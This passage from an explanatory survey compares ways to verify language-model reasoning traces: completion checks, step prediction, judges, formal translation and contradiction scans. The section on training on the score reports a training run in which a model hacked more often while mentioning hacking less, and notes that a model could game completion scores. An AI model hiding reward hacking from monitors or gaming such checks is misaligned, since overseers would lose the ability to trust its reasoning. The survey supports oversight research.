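Average alignment was 61.9%. In 58% of the mismatches the detectors recorded, the internal signal had already stabilised but the generator kept writing. These later steps seemed to contribute little to its answer. Replacing their text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and cutting the trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

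How early a model commits to an answer was almost uncorrelated with alignment, which is whether the trace reports an answer when the model reaches it (ρ = 0.05, p = 0.73, n = 56). With 56 data points, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.3, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. An early-answering score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring alignment.

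Alignment is a narrow measure. A trace could score highly if it states the answer at once and then gives a false reason for it. A trace with only true reasons could score badly because the answer doesn't appear until the end. The study also tracks only the correct answer, so it provides less evidence about how a model settles on a wrong one.

Text that contributes nothing to the generator's answer can still affect the completer's. If the generator's answer to the pen problem is fixed before it writes anything, a weaker model may still need the four steps to reach the same answer. A late rise in the completer's agreement therefore doesn't show that the generator's answer was still undetermined until then.

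Three judge models that saw only the text also had trouble telling when the generator formed its answer. They labelled 82% of the cases they inspected as early commitment, while the internal measurements mostly indicated continued writing after commitment. This is further evidence that a reader needs access to the generator to determine the timing.

### Finding missing steps

A second model is more useful when an unfaithful trace leaves a gap in the text. Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model* by deleting parts of traces and asking another model to predict what came next.

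Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 473 traces for interview-level programming problems. Ivanova and colleagues split the traces at line breaks and deleted each piece with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60%. They then gave a smaller model, QwQ-32B, the problem and the steps up to a certain point, and asked it to predict the next step. Claude judged whether the prediction captured the main reasoning of the actual next step. A trace's score was the share of its steps that QwQ-32B predicted correctly.

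This score separated intact traces from damaged ones almost perfectly. A method that needed less compute, measuring how improbable each token was under the smaller model, was much noisier. When Qwen3-8B was shown an entire trace at once and asked whether any steps were missing, it answered yes for 13% of intact traces and only 31% of those with a fifth of their pieces deleted.

Asking a model to predict the next step can reveal gaps that a completion check misses. If the pen trace goes straight from "12 × 8 = 96 pens" to "81 ÷ 9 = 9 packs", a completer can still finish correctly from either line. A model predicting the line after the first would probably write the missing subtraction, which wouldn't match the trace.

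The near-perfect result may not carry over to real hidden reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results and tested only one kind of task. Random deletions also leave abrupt breaks, while a model that omits a step may write a smooth transition. A missing step doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful, because a capable model may skip an obvious step.

A completion check can also catch a trace whose steps don't support its final answer. In one TRACE example, a horse moves around a chessboard collecting carrots, and the prompt begins with the correct answer, 0, disguised as a problem number. The model calculates a gain of 2 carrots, then concludes that the maximum is 0. A second model given the calculation without the disguised answer would probably answer 2, and the mismatch would show that the written reasoning didn't produce the first model's answer.

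The tester may not know that a prompt contains a hint. The completer is less likely to use the same shortcut as the generator if the tester removes problem numbers, file names and other details that the question doesn't need. If agreement falls after this change, the tester should run the generator on the shortened prompt too.

### Training on the score

A completion score could become less useful if a developer trained a model to raise it. A genuine derivation and a valid one written around a copied answer would earn the same reward, so training would not directly favor the faithful trace. The model might most easily raise its score by stating the answer earlier or making a weak argument more persuasive. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, training a small DeepSeek model to answer correctly more than tripled agreement among the models that read its traces, but did not make those readers more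 accurate.

Penalising high TRACE scores could also backfire. Wang and colleagues expect a model would learn to hack in a way that earns the reward only after the full trace, so that it looks as if it needed all its reasoning. They haven't tested this, but Google has measured a similar effect from training on the wording of traces.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

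If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. A monitor that counted only references to hacking would have recorded an improvement.

In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

The case is only indirect evidence about completion checks. Google's run applied training pressure to the content of the reasoning, while a completion score rewards text that leads another model to the same answer. The risk is similar, though, because both reward a property of the text regardless of what caused the answer. A developer who wants to use completion checks for monitoring should keep the scores out of the training reward and avoid using them as the main basis for choosing between training runs.

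*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes how the model is trained without changing the reward. One version prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt when the model's parameters are updated, so learning has to go through the trace. The paper's methods made models more open about using hints and exploiting tests. Because no monitor or second model supplies the reward, the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular reader, and a completion check can remain a separate test.

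## Choosing between completion and other ways to verify reasoning

Other methods test the correctness of each step in a trace more directly than a completion check does, and most cost less to run. A judge model can read the trace, a program can check a formal translation of it, or a tester can scan for contradictions between the reasoning and the stated answer. Like completion checks, these methods rely on the text, so they can't establish faithfulness.

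### Judging the whole trace

The simplest alternative is to give a judge model the question and the finished trace and ask for the first wrong step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how well eight models do this. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 difficult physics questions. Physicists and other language models looked for the first wrong step in the solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements.

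The judges' average balanced accuracy was 63.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty traces that a judge flags and the share of sound traces that it passes. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 84.4%, flagging 73% of the faulty traces and only 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the faulty traces but also 92% of the sound ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

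On average, the judges named the exact step in 26% of the faulty traces. Finding the step was hard even for the physicists and models that labelled the data. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time.

Telling the judges the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy to 79.6%, mainly because they could then see which traces ended in a wrong answer. It didn't detectably help with the 24 traces that contained a false step but reached the right answer. In 22 of those, the answer didn't depend on the false step.

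The judges also deferred to wrong answers. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 faulty traces and told seven of the judges that each trace's wrong answer was known to be correct. The judges flagged these traces 39 percentage points less often than when they had no reference answer. Fable 5's flagging rate fell from 83% to 19%.

A tester who combines a completion check with a judge should keep the check's result out of the judge's prompt. If the prompt includes the fact that a second model reached the same answer, the judge may be less likely to detect an error that both models made.

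### Judging one step at a time

A judge can overlook a small mistake in a long trace. To prevent this, *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) treats the trace as a dependency graph, where each statement is a node and arrows connect it to the statements it relies on. The judge checks every premise before the conclusion that depends on it and stops at the first failure.

Their clearest result comes from an artificial task. A program adds neighbouring numbers in a row to make a shorter row, and repeats this until one number remains. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. In about half of the 500 examples, one sum has a wrong digit.

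Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score (defined as in the earlier ProcessBench results) of 49.5 when it read all 28 additions at once and 98.1 when it saw one at a time. The result supports isolating steps, but not using a language model to check sums, which a calculator would do perfectly.

Ordinary solutions don't come with a graph, so on ProcessBench, the set of mathematical solutions with human-marked errors, Fang and colleagues had the judge check one paragraph at a time with all the earlier paragraphs as context. This is closer to reading in order than to following a graph. The table gives percentages for the olympiad-level problems, with whole-trace judging first and paragraph-by-paragraph judging second.

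| Judge | Sound solutions accepted | First errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0 / 74.9 | 25.4 / 30.1 | 32.7 / 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.0 / 79.9 | 22.4 / 55.0 | 35.9 / 65.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.0 / 64.6 | 30.9 / 57.0 | 46.0 / 60.5 |

(The paper's text gives 62.2 for Qwen2.5-32B, but calculating it from the two accuracies gives 65.2.) All three judges found more errors when they read one paragraph at a time, but the two larger ones also rejected more sound solutions. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly rejected 35% of them, up from 10% when it read the whole trace. The whole-trace figures come from the benchmark's published results, so differences in the set-up could explain part of the gap.

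False alarms add up as traces get longer. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject 45% of sound 30-step traces (1 − 0.98³⁰). Yeadon and colleagues reported their step-by-step results separately, partly for this reason.

Checking steps is still difficult on hard proofs. Hard2Verify contains 200 proofs that frontier models wrote for olympiad-level and Putnam problems, with a human verdict on every step. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the strongest process reward models in the benchmark's original tests scored only 0.35 to 0.60 out of 1.

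*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model rewrite a proof as separate modules and then check each one. This method matched the baseline on Hard2Verify, measured by the share of proofs in which the checker found every error, and beat it on ArxivMathGradingBench.

### Translating steps for a program to check

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate a trace into a small formal language so that a program can check as much of it as possible. The method has five stages:

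1. A model reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. For the pen problem, these include 12 boxes, 8 pens per box and 15 faulty pens. The model doesn't see the trace, so it can't leave out a fact to make a bad step look right.
2. A model translates each step of the trace into a calculation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion, and lists the earlier statements it depends on.
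3. A program checks that no step relies on a later one, redoes the calculations and tests any constraint that has a mathematical form.
4. A model audits the rest, including whether each deduction follows from its premises.
5. If a check fails, the generator receives the step number and the reason, and writes a new trace. This can happen up to five times.

On the grade-school problems in ProcessBench (GSM8K), the verifier accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. How reliable a verdict is also depends on how common errors are. If 20% of traces are faulty, about 97% of the traces that pass will be sound, but about a third of the traces that fail will also be sound.

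The program handled 80.7% of the checks on calculation steps for AIME problems, but only 2.8% on a test about family relationships in stories. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks with model audits, the number of AIME problems solved after repairs fell from 27 to 25 out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each reasoning step into first-order logic so that a solver can check whether it follows from the premises. Suppose a trace states that Charlie, who was born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. The solver can't derive this from the birth year alone, so a model supplies the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Even with that premise, the claim that Charlie is at most 15 wouldn't follow.

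| Test | Traces that passed | Right answers among passes | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

On the logic test, passing the completion check was a good sign that an answer was right, but on the biomedical test it added little evidence. Failing was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. On tax law, about five in six traces with right answers failed, although some may have had real gaps in their reasoning.

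The solver's proof also applies only to the translation, so it may not support the original trace if the model mistranslates a step or supplies a false premise.

Checking equations misses a trace that carries out the wrong plan correctly. The detector in *Detection Is Not Enough* looked for false equations, unused numbers and similar signs of error. It flagged only 12% of wrong-plan failures, compared with 18% of correct traces.

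To catch wrong plans, the study turned each trace into a formula and changed one number in the question. It then compared the formula's result with the generator's answer to the changed question. For example, if the pen problem has 21 boxes instead of 12, the formula from a sound trace gives €68.

Of the traces that passed this test, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% of all traces tested. But 45.5% of correct traces failed, partly because the generator often got the changed question wrong. A wrong trace can also pass if the generator repeats the same wrong plan.

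### Scanning for contradictions with the answer

A contradiction scan checks whether the stated answer follows from the reasoning, without judging whether either is correct. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for six problems in stored transcripts of safety evaluations:

- The text doesn't engage with the question.
- The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions.
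- The reasoning is too confused to reach a conclusion.
- The answer goes against the reasoning's conclusion.
- The answer ignores specific points that the reasoning raised.
- The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer.

Santano first tried the scanner on 60 labelled transcripts, many of them real transcripts with a deliberate inconsistency added. Precision was 0.96, so nearly all its flags were right, and recall was 0.71, so it missed 29% of the inconsistencies. It caught none of the five examples with incompatible arguments. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scanner, precision was only 0.73 and recall was 0.63.

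The scanner flagged between 0% and 26% of new transcripts from three generators, depending on the generator and the evaluation. Most flags were for thin or missing reasoning, often on multiple-choice questions. The 26% was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose interface returned only summaries of its reasoning, so the full reasoning may have been more substantial. At least one flagged DeepSeek transcript had no reasoning text. Santano had to leave out GPT-5.4 because its transcripts contained no reasoning.

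The scan is more useful when the answer contradicts a clear conclusion in the reasoning. In one case, Gemini had to identify which stage of its development a piece of text came from. The summary of its reasoning ended by favouring evaluation, but its answer was pretraining. A completion check could also catch this mismatch, as in the chessboard example.

### Two errors that cancel

Errors that cancel are a hard case for any method that relies on the final answer. Here is a flawed solution to the pen problem that still reaches the correct answer of €36:

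1. 12 × 8 = 86 pens.
2. 86 − 15 = 81 good pens.
3. 81 ÷ 9 = 9 packs.
4. 9 × 4 = 36, so the shop takes €36.

The generator loses ten pens in step 1 and gets them back in step 2.

Suppose the tester cuts the trace after step 1, before the second error. A completer that builds on 86 gets 71 good pens, which fill 7 packs with 8 pens left over, so it answers €28. This differs from the generator's €36, which reveals a problem. But a more careful completer that corrects 86 to 96 also gets €36, so the check misses the fault.

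A cut after step 2 is too late, because the prefix already has the correct number of good pens.

If the completer follows the error, agreement would fall when the trace is cut after step 1 and recover when it is cut after step 2. A harmless detour produces the same pattern, so the tester would need to read the steps to tell an error from a detour. A rule that ignores temporary drops, such as the best reachable value, would miss the error.

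A completion check can also miss an error that is too small to change the final answer. In the earlier version of this trace, the generator wrote 12 × 8 = 98. A completer that continues correctly from there gets 83 good pens, which still fill only 9 packs, so it would agree with the generator at both cuts.

A competent judge should flag step 1, and a program would flag both false equations. How to grade the later steps is less clear. Step 3 has correct arithmetic and uses the right number of pens, but it depends on two false statements. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by discarding every step after the first error from its dataset.

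A program that only evaluates equations would miss cancelling errors in how the generator read the question. Suppose it reads 12 boxes as 11 and 15 faulty pens as 7. Then 11 × 8 = 88 and 88 − 7 = 81 are both true, and the answer is still €36. These are the results to expect for each version:

| Check | False arithmetic | Misread question |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, cut after step 1 | €28 if the completer follows the error, €36 if it repairs it | €32 if the completer follows the error, €36 if it repairs it |
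| Completion, cut after step 2 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Judge | Should flag step 1 | Should flag step 1 if it rereads the question |
| Program that only evaluates equations | Flags steps 1 and 2 | Passes |
| Translation with facts taken separately from the question | Flags steps 1 and 2 | Should flag the wrong quantities |
| Contradiction scan | Passes | Passes |

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied correct answers that a small Qwen model reached through unsound reasoning. They counted 131 flaws of six kinds. In 22 cases, an unsound method happened to give the right number, and in 15, the error didn't affect the answer. The largest group, 34 cases, involved operations whose conditions the model hadn't checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. An equation checker or a completer could easily miss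 these.

Stronger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions on which every right answer from the small model had unsound reasoning. On these questions, GPT-5's reasoning was unsound for 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's for 12 of 25. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions because of how the questions were selected.

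### Retrying after a flag

Finding a bad trace doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* tested this with LLaMA-2-7B-chat on 1,319 grade-school problems. The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, and the model retried all 540 questions. The retries corrected 58 wrong answers but replaced 50 of the 67 right answers with wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 27.8% to 28.4%, which was not a statistically significant change.

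The net change in right answers is:

N × [πR − (1 − π)D]

N is the number of flagged answers and π is the share of them that are wrong. R is the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D is the share of right answers that it breaks. Retrying helps only when:

π > D / (R + D)

With R at 12.3% and D at 74.6%, at least 85.9% of flagged answers must be wrong for retries to break even. Of the answers the detector flagged, 87.6% were wrong, just above the threshold. Even a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 right answers from 540 retries, because the model rarely corrected its mistakes.

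The formula applies to any model, but these rates come from a model that is very weak by current standards. If a stronger generator corrected 40% of its wrong answers and changed 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, retries would help whenever more than 20% of flagged answers were wrong.

Results varied in other experiments. With feedback from *VeryTrace*, a Qwen3 reasoning model improved from 25 to 27 correct answers on 30 AIME problems, and from 60% to 89% on 300 robot-planning tasks. Planning may benefit more because the feedback can identify the exact move that breaks a rule. Llama-3.3-70B also improved, from 1 to 8 correct answers on AIME, but its feedback came from the much stronger Qwen model.

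On all three tests, feedback from the logic solver in *VERICOT* raised the share of traces that passed verification. On ProofWriter, the share rose from 45% to 60%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two tests, accuracy rose by less than two points. The feedback improved the model's ability to write traces that the solver could verify more than it improved the model's accuracy.

### How the methods compare

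| Method | Inputs | Errors it catches best | Typical false alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion check | Question, trace, answer and a second model | Missing steps, and mistakes that change the conclusion | A weak completer fails from a sound prefix | High: about 80 trace lengths with the baseline and controls |
| Judge, whole trace | Question, trace and a capable judge | False statements and misread questions | The judge rejects a sound but unfamiliar step, or an idea that the generator tried and dropped | Low: one reading and a verdict |
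| Judge, step by step | The same, with the trace split into steps | Small slips in long traces | One mistaken verdict fails the whole trace | Medium: one call per step |
| Translation and program checks | Question, trace, a translating model and a checker | False arithmetic, broken constraints and invalid deductions | The translation fails, or a sound step relies on an unstated premise | Medium to high: translation, plus audits of steps the program can't check |
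| Contradiction scan | Question, trace, answer and a capable scanner | Answers that depart from the reasoning | The transcript has only a summary, or no reasoning | Low: one call per transcript |

The claim about judges' false alarms is partly an inference. Yeadon and colleagues found that exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement among their human annotators, and it is probably difficult for judge models to assess too.

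### Which method to use first

None of these studies compared different orders of methods, so the orders below are inferences. "Tested" means that at least one study measured that step on similar material.

For arithmetic with checkable steps:

1. Recalculate every equation with a program, and compare the starting numbers with the question. (Tested on grade-school problems by Zhong and colleagues.)
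2. Have a judge check whether the plan fits the question, without telling it the correct answer. (Tested on physics solutions, inferred for simpler arithmetic.)
3. If the answer is important, run a completion check with at least one early cut. (Inferred.)
4. Measure how often retries repair and break answers before replacing any flagged ones. (The formula is exact, but the measured rates come from one weak model.)

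For an open-ended argument:

1. Have a judge check one paragraph at a time, with the earlier paragraphs as context. (Tested on mathematics, inferred for other arguments.)
2. Scan for a conclusion that departs from the reasoning. (Tested on safety evaluations, including open-ended moral questions.)
3. Run a completion check from a cut before the argument states its conclusion, and use a judge to compare the two conclusions. A different conclusion may be equally defensible, so the tester should read the mismatches before treating them as errors. (Inferred.)
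4. Translate only the parts that apply explicit rules, such as a statute, into logic. (Tested on tax law, where most traces failed to pass.)

For a stored transcript whose generator is no longer available:

1. Confirm that the transcript contains the full reasoning and not just a summary. (Inferred from the problems in Santano's data.)
2. Try a contradiction scanner on labelled examples, then run it on the stored transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the software that Santano used, supports both steps. (Tested.)
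3. Have a judge read the transcripts that pass. (Tested on newly written traces, but a judge needs only the text.)
4. Run a completion check on the most important ones. This still works because the second model needs only the question and the stored trace. The tester can plant errors in the prefix as a control, but can't draw a new trace from the generator or test whether the stored one is faithful. (Inferred.)
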